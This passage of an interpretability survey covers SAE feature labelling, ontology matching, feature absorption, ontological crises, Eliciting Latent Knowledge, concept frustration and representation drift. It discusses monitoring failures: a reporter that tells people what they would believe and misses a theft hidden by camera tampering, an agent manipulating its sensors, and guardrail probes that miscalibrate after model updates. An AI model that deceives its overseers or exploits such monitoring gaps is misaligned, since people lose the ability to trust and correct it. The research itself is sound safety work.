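Simon and Zou counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain. One of their features is active on two positions in an enzyme domain called tyrosine recombinase. On the 45 test examples, its precision was perfect, and its recall was 0.011 by amino acid but 1.0 by domain. Counting recall by domain is more useful for finding features, but it changes what the name means. A perfect F1 now shows that the feature is active somewhere in every such domain and nowhere else. This feature is named after the whole domain, although it detects only part of it.

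Up to 2,548 features in a layer had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons. The dictionary is 32 times larger than the set of neurons, so the share of units with a match rose only from 14% to 25%. The number of different concepts matched also grew, from 15 to 143. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on it, hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, but none matched a more complex biological concept. The more complex matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 has learned.

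Some apparent errors were missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a conserved position in a pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot, but a second database confirmed that the protein has the pattern. Missing labels make a feature's precision look lower than it is.

Fewer than 20% of the features could be labelled with Swiss-Prot concepts, and some of the rest may have no human name. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was only weakly correlated with how well Claude could describe it (0.11), so the two methods are complementary. However, Claude also saw each protein's database information, so a good prediction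 might partly come from recognising protein families.

A feature can also match a label with high precision yet represent a more specific concept. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on a small transformer that models the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank health study. The code for acid reflux accounts for 98.6% of one feature's total activation, so matching codes alone would name it "reflux". But the feature is active at only 31% of reflux diagnoses. Patients who also have a record of gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach or upper gut) account for 99.6% of its activation, compared with 31.2% of reflux diagnoses overall. The rule "reflux, in a patient who also has gastritis or duodenitis" predicted the feature's activity almost perfectly on held-out patients. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis to 128 records activated the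 feature in 98.4% of them.

The comparison with what is usual for the same diagnosis exposed both the better name and features with no medical meaning. One such feature is active on self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July, apparently because the database fills in that date when the true one is missing. When Antal and colleagues moved the events to 15 June, the feature was no longer active.

Studies differ in what they count as a match. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and found at least one significant annotation for 52.4% of 82,525 features. An annotation is significant if the feature's overlap with a known gene set is larger than chance would explain. A feature can pass that test with an F1 far below 0.5, so the percentage isn't comparable with the one for ESM-2.

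### Linking features to ontologies

An ontology adds relations to a list of concepts. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), for example, lets people declare that the class Author is a subclass of Person, which means that every author is a person. Most studies that link SAE features to ontologies test only whether the features can identify the same class in two different ontologies.

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, used ontologies about academic conferences and a reference list of 174 matching pairs of classes. They turned each class into a short text, for example one saying that an author is a kind of person and writes contributions. They machine-translated the texts into French and Chinese, ran every version through Google's small Gemma 2 model, and recorded which SAE features were active. Features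 that respond to English spelling or grammar should not be active on the translations, so they kept only the features active in both languages and averaged their strengths. They then measured the cosine similarity between classes and correlated it with whether the classes were paired in the reference list.

| Text made from the class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
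| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Verbose | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging across languages helped in every case, though the gain for verbose texts in French was tiny and all the correlations are modest. It is less clear that the remaining features capture meaning. For one version of Author, three features remained, which according to their automatic descriptions respond to the token "Sant", to numerical outputs and to the token "N". Either the descriptions are wrong or the match rests on something other than authorship. Removing the same number of features at random would show how much of the gain comes from the translation.

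Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, address the same problem on a larger scale and with better controls. Their method, SAE-IDF, matches entries between ontologies, database tables, programming languages and systems for formal mathematics. A language model reads each entry in its original context, such as a class with examples of its members. An SAE converts the activations into feature strengths, and the method multiplies each strength by a weight that favours rare features:

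weight of a feature = ln(N / (1 + n)), or zero if this is negative

N is the number of entries and n is the number on which the feature is active. With 1,000 entries, a feature active on 999 gets a weight of zero, and one active on nine gets 4.6. The method then ranks candidates by the cosine similarity of the weighted strengths. Yang and colleagues mostly measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct entry ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. The table gives some of their results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

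| Task | Raw activations | SAE features, unweighted | Random directions, weighted | SAE features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in two knowledge graphs (NELL to DBpedia) | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Chinese to English ontology terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Formal mathematics (Lean 4 to Metamath) | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |

The weights and the feature directions both matter. Without the weights, a few features that are active on nearly everything dominate every comparison. Random directions with the same weights did worse than the raw activations on every task. A simpler fix, which removes the main direction that all the activations share, did equally well on the Chinese terms (0.760) but made the mathematics task harder.

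The similarity is a sum over features, so one can see how much each feature contributes to a match. For example, the Chinese term for "fee" shares no words with its English counterpart, "fee for conference". The correct term ranked 13th with raw activations, 40th with unweighted features and first with weighted features. A feature described as "fees and payment structures" contributed 88% of the weighted similarity.

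In one case, this kind of matching wrongly paired the Chinese term for "has first name" with "has name", because both English terms shared a leading feature, "variable names in programming code". An ontology would record that having a first name is a special case of having a name. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two terms is more general. Every entry in the tests is also guaranteed a counterpart, which would not be true of two independently built ontologies.

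Finding relations between features requires another method. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a graph of features from a biology textbook. They first discarded features that were just as active on history and geology textbooks, or whose descriptions didn't fit the sentences that activated them. They then linked features that tend to be active in the same sentences. If one feature is active in 40 sentences, another in 30, and both in 20, then at least one is active in 50, and the strength of the link is 20/50, or 0.4. Network Dissection uses the same ratio for pixels.

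In the resulting graph, 87% of the total link strength joined features from the same chapter. This figure is not fully independent of the earlier filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, as Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge. A language model then labelled the links by comparing sentences where both features were active with sentences where only one was. The comparison helped explain a strong link between a feature described as "yellow" and one described as "national park". The sentences where both were active were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link concerned a place name rather than a colour.

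A second graph links features in one layer to those they appear to support in the next. Winnicki and colleagues present these links as plausible explanations, without claiming they are the model's unique causal structure. Neither graph contains the strict "is a kind of" relation of an ontology, and frequent co-occurrence doesn't establish that relation. "Lung" and "oxygen" often appear together, but neither is a kind of the other.

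Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, test this relation by swapping parts of activations between inputs. The base input might concern Amsterdam, a city, and the source input Australia, a country. If the part copied from source to base stores only the class, the model should now complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. A second set of tests does the same for "is a subclass of". In two Qwen3 models, subspaces learned by distributed alignment search gave the best results, ahead of selected SAE features. The models do store something that controls their answers about classes, but the swaps only partly separated it from other facts about the subject.

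### Why the map is rarely one to one

In ESM-2, up to 2,548 features in a layer correspond to at most 143 Swiss-Prot concepts, an average of at least 17 features per concept, whereas an ontology would have one entry for each. This mismatch takes several forms, and each disrupts "is a kind of" relations differently.

In feature splitting, a single feature of a small SAE becomes two or more features in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this with the first letters of words. It trains a probe on the single most useful SAE feature for a letter, then on the best two, and checks whether F1 jumps. F1 jumps for "starts with L", so two features share that concept, but it hardly changes for "starts with N", where one feature is enough. After a split, the general concept exists only as "either of these features", so no single feature represents "L-word" in a statement such as "every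 L-word is a word". The new features may also cover parts of the old concept rather than kinds of it. In ESM-2, for example, three neighbouring features peak at different regions of the binding site of kinases (a family of enzymes).

Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one, which then stays silent on them. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an activation for "dog" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "animal" and one for "dog":

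- With a separate feature for each direction, both have a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2.
- With one feature that points halfway between the directions, a strength of 1.41 rebuilds the activation exactly, so the penalty is 1.41.

The SAE therefore does better if its "dog" feature includes the "animal" direction and its "animal" feature does not activate on dogs. If 20 of 100 animal passages are about dogs, the "animal" feature still has perfect precision, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. It would easily pass a threshold of 0.5 and keep its name, but a monitor that used it would miss every passage about dogs.

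Absorption has a worse effect on the ontology. A natural test of "a dog is a kind of animal" is whether the "animal" feature is active whenever the "dog" feature is. After absorption, the two are never active together, so dogs and animals look like separate categories. The features' directions still suggest a connection, because the "dog" feature now lies 45 degrees from the "animal" feature instead of 90.

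Some general features do remain active on the specific cases they cover, as they should. Simon and Zou describe three features with the same Swiss-Prot label, for a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors. One is active almost exclusively on that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to barrels in many proteins, including that family, and have F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. The label fits only the first feature, because labeling by F1 gave the two general ones the name of a special case.

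It is unclear whether larger dictionaries would solve these problems. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concepts, a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity recovers general and specific concepts together. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in the two largest dictionaries, and some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. Both findings could be right if the dictionaries in *A is for Absorption* were still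 of intermediate size or were too sparse. Nobody has yet shown the same recovery of general features in a chat model's activations.

A concept can also be spread over many features without any of them being a version of it. When Yang and colleagues broke down their correct matches, one or two rare features usually accounted for a match between ontology terms. For programs, table columns and formal mathematics, it took 10 to 21 features to account for half the similarity. In one problem about rounding numbers down, the leading feature, "floor and rounding operations", contributed only 9%. An ontology could have an entry for such a concept, but the entry would have to point to a weighted set of features. To test whether one such concept is a kind of another, researchers would have to compare two sets that may share many features.

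## What if people and models divide the world differently?

A human concept can be mapped onto a network only if the network has some counterpart to it. In 2022, Been Kim, who led the work on concept activation vectors, pictured human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets: H, the concepts people have, and M, the concepts machines have. A mapping can link only concepts in the overlap. People also have concepts that a given network lacks (H − M), and the network may rely on some that people lack (M − H).

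*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives a possible example of M − H, the concepts that models have and people don't. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move unlike those top players usually make, and went on to win. Nobody has yet identified the general pattern behind the move, if there was one. But people can learn machine concepts. In 2023, Kim and a different group of colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a related program, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles.

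Hewitt and colleagues expect human and model concepts to differ even where they overlap. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human concept everywhere.

### Do machine concepts need new words?

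More broadly, they propose coining words for machine concepts. A good word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse, and it combines with other words.

Existing words may be enough if one uses several of them. For example, no single term fits the reflux feature from the UK Biobank study, but a short phrase does. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may be possible for any concept, though they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a definition every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

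This concession weakens the claim in Hewitt and colleagues' title. If an accurate description exists, people can understand the concept without a new word, and the word only makes it easier to discuss. The case for new words is stronger when nobody has found a description, or when the description is too long to use. Even then, as the researchers acknowledge, a label only lets people refer to the concept, and people still have to learn what it means.

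They also tried the idea on Gemma, an open Google model. They added a made-up word to its vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents the word at the network's input. The training data were pairs of preferred and rejected replies to prompts containing the word. All other weights stayed fixed, so prompts without the word worked as before.

One such word replaced "ensure" in prompts asking for replies of several hundred words. Gemma never met the length limits in the test when the prompt used ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. Another word made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma mostly guesses 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten evenly random guesses would have a 69% chance. Both words improved control over Gemma's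 output, but length and variety are human concepts that English can already express.

A word for Gemma's own idea of a good reply is closer to M − H. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word on pairs of replies that Gemma had scored high and low. When they asked for replies that were "extremely" or "extremely not" the new word, Gemma gave them average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. They used existing words to explain the new one, reading some of the replies and describing them in ordinary English. A recipe that was "extremely" the new word was effusive, and the opposite reply refused to give a recipe at all.

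Another objection is that the gap between human and model concepts will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite, because a system that outperforms people probably uses concepts people don't have. Neither side offers measurements of the gap over time.

### Goals defined in a discarded world model

In AI safety, the mismatch first appeared as a problem about goals. An agent chooses actions using a model of its environment, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent adopts a better model without those things, its goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model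 may contain no clearly defined atoms.

One way out is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since the possible sensor readings stay the same. But de Blanc objects that people want changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate its sensors instead. He proposes translating the goal. A map φ gives, for each state of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The value of a new state s is then an average of the old values:

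U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over the old states t

To find φ, de Blanc also fits a second map in the opposite direction and requires each model to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

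His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, with values rounded. The last column shows an invented second goal.

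| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly because the right end looks different from every other cell. The invented goal has no exact counterpart, though the map still gives a definite answer, cell 4. We can't tell from the method whether a programmer who wanted the third cell would accept that answer.

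The method also requires someone to write out both models in full, with the same actions and observations. Nobody has written out the model inside a neural network. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

### Translating what a model knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this harder case in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.

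A second network, the reporter, reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
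- A human simulator uses only the actions and the camera footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | no | no | no |
| Later: a theft hidden by camera tampering | no | no | yes |

The translator and the simulator give identical answers in training, so the labels can't favour the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. A linear probe has the same ambiguity. If it has a high AUC on human labels, its direction might represent "this request is harmful" or "people would call this request harmful", and only cases where people are wrong can distinguish the two.

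Christiano and colleagues define ontology identification as the problem of finding how a predictor's probabilistic model of the world corresponds to the human one. The predictor might work at a lower level than people do, with atoms instead of objects, or at a higher level, forecasting social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither description.

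"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looked for training methods that would favour the translator, then tried to construct a case in which each one fails. One method is to penalise complicated reporters. This could favour the translator, which only needs definitions of the concepts in question, while a simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. But the definitions get longer as the predictor's model moves further from the human one, and the human model stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the simulator is simpler. Penalising computation time looked more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The report could not rule out that this would succeed with the right training data.

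These worst-case arguments about imagined networks show that training on human labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but not how often real training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Concept frustration

A missing concept may leave traces in the relations between known ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But suppose the Earth is a ball of radius 1, and a traveller at the equator, 1.57 from each pole along the surface, descends halfway to the centre. Measured along a sphere of radius 0.5, both distances are now 0.79. Someone without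 the concept of depth can't make sense of both distances shrinking.

To look for such cases, Parisini and colleagues train two models on the same activations. One is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses only those predictions to do a task. It provides a direction for each named concept. The other is an SAE, whose features might include the missing concept. They then take two named concepts and one SAE feature and compute the three similarities between their directions, each from −1 to 1. The triplet is frustrated if

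sign(similarity of the two concepts) ≠ sign(similarity of concept 1 to the feature × similarity of concept 2 to the feature)

Suppose the directions for the two pole distances have a similarity of −0.2, and there are three features:

| Feature | Similarity to north distance | Similarity to south distance | Product | Frustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 | no |
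| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | yes |

Feature A behaves like depth. Both distances fall as feature A rises, which suggests that the distances rise and fall together, although their similarity to each other is negative. The pair's score is the largest absolute product among the frustrated features, which here is 0.30.

Frustration is a tension between the concepts, not a logical contradiction, because three directions can have exactly these similarities. The geometry also limits the score to at most (1 − |s|)/2, where s is the similarity of the two named concepts. This limit is 0.4 when s is −0.2 but only 0.05 when s is −0.9, so the method is least sensitive for concepts that are almost exact opposites.

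### Weighting similarity by the task

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every part of the activation space alike, including parts that don't matter for the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to do the task from the activations. Let p be its predicted probability for an input, and g the gradient of its score, as in TCAV. The weighted similarity of a concept direction q and a feature direction d is proportional to

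the average of p(1 − p) × (g·q) × (g·d)

over the inputs for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two directions count as similar if moving along either one changes the classifier's score in the same way. The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to uncertain cases, with 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.16 at p = 0.8.

The weighting can reverse the sign of a similarity. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8. If the task depends only on the first coordinate, g is (1, 0) and both directions raise the score equally, so their weighted similarity is +1.

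Parisini and colleagues tested the method on simulated positions in a round world and a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. The activations were noisy mixtures of the two distances and depth, and the task was to tell whether a position was near a fixed point. Across 50 simulations of each world, the weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one (p = 0.0054). The unweighted score did not differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118).

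This is weaker support than the p-value suggests. The flat world should have no frustration, yet its score was well above zero. Parisini and colleagues also chose the range of 0.2 to 0.8 because it separated the two worlds best, though other ranges gave similar results. The simulation also doesn't quite match the explanation, because the distances to the two poles oppose each other only at a fixed depth. The simulated depths vary evenly from the surface to the centre, which gives the two distances a positive covariance of about 0.05. Both distances fall with depth, so the sign rule applied to these covariances finds no frustration, and the score may distinguish the worlds for another reason.

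In a further 600 simulated datasets, Parisini and colleagues controlled directly how hidden concepts related to the known ones.

| Hidden concepts | Accuracy with known concepts only | Accuracy with all activations | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent of the known ones | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.016 |
| consistent with them | 71.8% | 93.6% | 0.028 |
| frustrating | 69.9% | 93.6% | 0.037 |

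Frustration lowered the accuracy of the concept bottleneck model without making the task itself harder. The score was highest with frustrating concepts, but it also rose when the hidden concepts were consistent with the known ones. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the concepts are frustrating.

### Sarcasm, gulls and terns

The tests on real data used one language task and one vision task. The language task was to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from the activations of DeBERTa, a small language model. The named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. The vision task was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 pictures. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together in these birds, but a solid wing pattern is linked positively to white upperparts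 and negatively to a gull-like shape.

In each task, Parisini and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck model that had only the first two concepts with one that had all three. Adding the missing concept lowered the average weighted score for the original pair from 0.045 to 0.005 in the language task and from 0.068 to 0.006 in the vision task (p = 0.0488 for both). The unweighted score did not change significantly in either task. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for sarcasm and from 64% to 76% for birds, but neither gain was statistically significant.

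Those p-values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten overlapping splits of one dataset, which are not independent. The researchers did not compare the result with adding a third concept that fits the other two, so any extra concept might have lowered the score. Most importantly, they already knew what was missing. The method has yet to reveal a concept nobody had thought of, and if it did, it would point to an SAE feature that someone would still have to interpret.

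Parisini and colleagues mention other limits. Their theory assumes linear relations and normally distributed concepts, the score depends only on the most frustrating feature, and the weighting comes from a very simple classifier. They have not yet applied the method to large models.

### How far do the two sets overlap?

Other studies start from a list of human concepts and check how well a network's units match it. They can estimate how many human concepts have a counterpart in the network, but they can't detect concepts that the network has and people don't.

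Rocchi and colleagues made this comparison for image models, again using a concept bottleneck model for the human concepts and an SAE for the network's. They compared the two using concept cones. A dictionary's cone contains every vector that can be built by adding its directions together with strengths of zero or more. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1). If the SAE has found the human concepts, their directions should lie in the SAE's cone, and a few SAE features should be enough to build each one.

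The table shows results for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Coverage measures how much of the human concept directions a sparse sum of SAE features can rebuild. R² measures how well all the SAE features together predict the strengths of the human concepts, where 1 is perfect. F1 measures how well the most active features on a picture match its most active human concepts.

| Pictures | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 |
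|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Birds | random weights | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | random weights | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Coverage is misleading on its own, because random directions can produce a cone that contains almost anything. On ImageNet, the other two measures show that the trained features together carry much of the information about the human concepts, but individual features rarely match them. The network seems to divide that information into different units than the human labels do. Part of the mismatch may come from the SAE, since coverage of the bird concepts in DINOv2 ranged from 0.14 to 0.75 across six SAE designs. Rocchi and colleagues also warn that the human concepts are only a partial reference, limited by what people chose to label.

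People and language models agree much more closely on which concepts are similar. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, using a method called ExpertLens. For each concept, they collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, then tested how well each neuron told the two groups apart. Neurons that passed a threshold counted as experts for that concept. The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share divided by the number of experts for either one (intersection over union).

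Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these similarities with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.70 for a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.79 for one with 12 billion, close to the 0.84 between people. Cosine similarity between the words' activations reached a correlation of only 0.25 with the human ratings. That comparison favours the neurons, because the neurons were identified from hundreds of sentences while the activations came from single words. They also caution that similarity may be too easy a test, since even the smallest model did well.

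The neurons also partly reflect "is a kind of" relations. Of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". Across ten such groups, the figure ranged from 32% to 76%, compared with at most 15% when the researchers shuffled the categories. So a general concept can share neurons with its specific cases, even though absorption in an SAE may keep the general feature from activating on them. The overlap might partly reflect the test sentences, since a text about dogs often mentions animals too. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test how activating the shared neurons changes the model's output, so it is unknown whether the model uses them to treat a dog as an animal.

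## What can change when a model is retrained?

A concept mapping describes one fixed set of weights. Further training changes the weights, and researchers call almost any resulting change inside the network "drift". The word covers six kinds of change to the model, and researchers also use it when only their measuring tool has changed.

| What changes | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
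| Direction | The concept lies along a different vector | Angle between the old and new directions |
| All activations | Activations shift or rescale, whatever the input is about | Distance between average activations on the same texts, and the ratio of their spreads |
| Frequency | The feature is active more or less often | Share of a fixed set of texts on which it is active |
| Inputs | The feature is active on different texts | Overlap between the old and new sets of activating texts |
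| Effect | The same direction changes the output differently | Steering or ablation in both versions |
| Set of concepts | A concept splits, merges with another or disappears | Matching features across versions, and training new probes |
| Only the tool | The model's concept is unchanged, but the probe, SAE or test conditions are not | Repeating the measurement on an unchanged model |

### Directions and whole spaces

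*Capsule Lens* (2026) measures how far a concept's direction moves using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. In one model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the distances at one layer ranged from 0.018 to 0.033 across the plotted concepts, which correspond to turns of 11 to 15 degrees.

Retraining can also shift a model's activations together without changing the direction that represents any concept. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this shift as the distance between the average activations on a set of prompts before and after fine-tuning. The shift can reflect what the model was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model trained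 on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference in activations corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding more of this difference to the model's activations made it start a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Removing the difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their training topic and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift, so the shift may be much weaker after broader training.

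Retraining could rotate one concept's direction without changing the rest of the model's representation, or the reverse, so *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) measures the two changes separately. After another kind of reinforcement learning, both the direction that separates reasoning from factual recall and the wider representation had changed. Probes could still distinguish reasoning tasks from recall tasks almost perfectly, even at layers where that direction had rotated.

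### What a rotation or a shift does to a probe

Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two round clouds. Each has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. A probe w of length one points from the negative centre to the positive one. A random positive example then scores D higher than a random negative one on average, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that the positive example scores higher is

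AUC = Φ(D / √2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose retraining turns the line between the centres by an angle t, while w stays as it was. Only the part of the separation that lies along w still counts, and that part is D cos t:

AUC of the frozen probe = Φ(D cos t / √2)

When D = 3, a turn of 30 degrees lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.967. For a concept that was harder to detect before the turn, with D = 1.5, the same turn lowers it from 0.856 to 0.821, a drop about twice as large. Small turns lower the AUC only slightly because the cosine changes slowly near zero degrees.

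The formula assumes that the spread along w stays the same. If the spread doubled, the AUC for D = 3 would fall to 0.856 without any rotation, the same loss as from a 60-degree turn. The spread could grow for the probe in the earlier example, which cancelled out a text's formality. If retraining moved only the formality direction, the cancellation would fail and formality would add noise to the scores.

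A shift has a different effect. Suppose the two centres score 0 and 3, and the alarm threshold is halfway, at 1.5. The next table compares several changes. Misses are examples of the concept that score below the threshold.

| Change, for D = 3 | AUC | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The classes turn 30 degrees around their midpoint | 0.967 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
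| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| Every score doubles | 0.983 | 22.7% | 1.2% |

Shifting or rescaling all the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, and a new threshold fully restores the original accuracy. After a rotation, a new threshold can only trade false positives against misses. Recovering the lost accuracy requires finding a new direction or realigning the activations.

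Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same pattern in public models. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept both fixed when they replaced the model with a later version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled or at least halved, yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. When a second chat version replaced the first, false alarms nearly vanished, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

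Changes in the average and spread of the benign scores accounted for most of the change in the false-positive rate. In a second set of 63 comparisons, a calculation based on those two changes reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly changed. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

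Retraining can change a concept's direction, how well the old probe ranks examples, and the error rates its threshold gives. These are separate questions, and a high AUC shows only that the probe still ranks examples well.

### Changes in use, inputs and effect

A feature can keep its direction while the model uses it more or less. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty that limited how far its representation moved. The original sparse autoencoder still fitted the activations, so they could compare its features before and after fine-tuning. They found that the model had changed which features it used.

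A feature's meaning can change even if its frequency doesn't. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 test texts both before and after an update, but only 60 of those texts are the same. The frequency is unchanged, but the overlap (intersection over union) is 60/140, or 0.43. If the original test set contains only texts from the shared 60, the feature will seem unchanged.

Retraining can change the effect of a direction even when the direction changes little. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They gave the same reasoning texts to Llama-3.1-8B and to the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. For each model, they computed a steering vector from its activations shortly before the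 backtracking began. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but didn't have that effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. They are less sure what it represents. The direction is active in many contexts and doesn't reliably predict backtracking, so "backtracking" describes its effect in the reasoning model but may not describe its meaning in either model. The evidence comes from a single pair of models.

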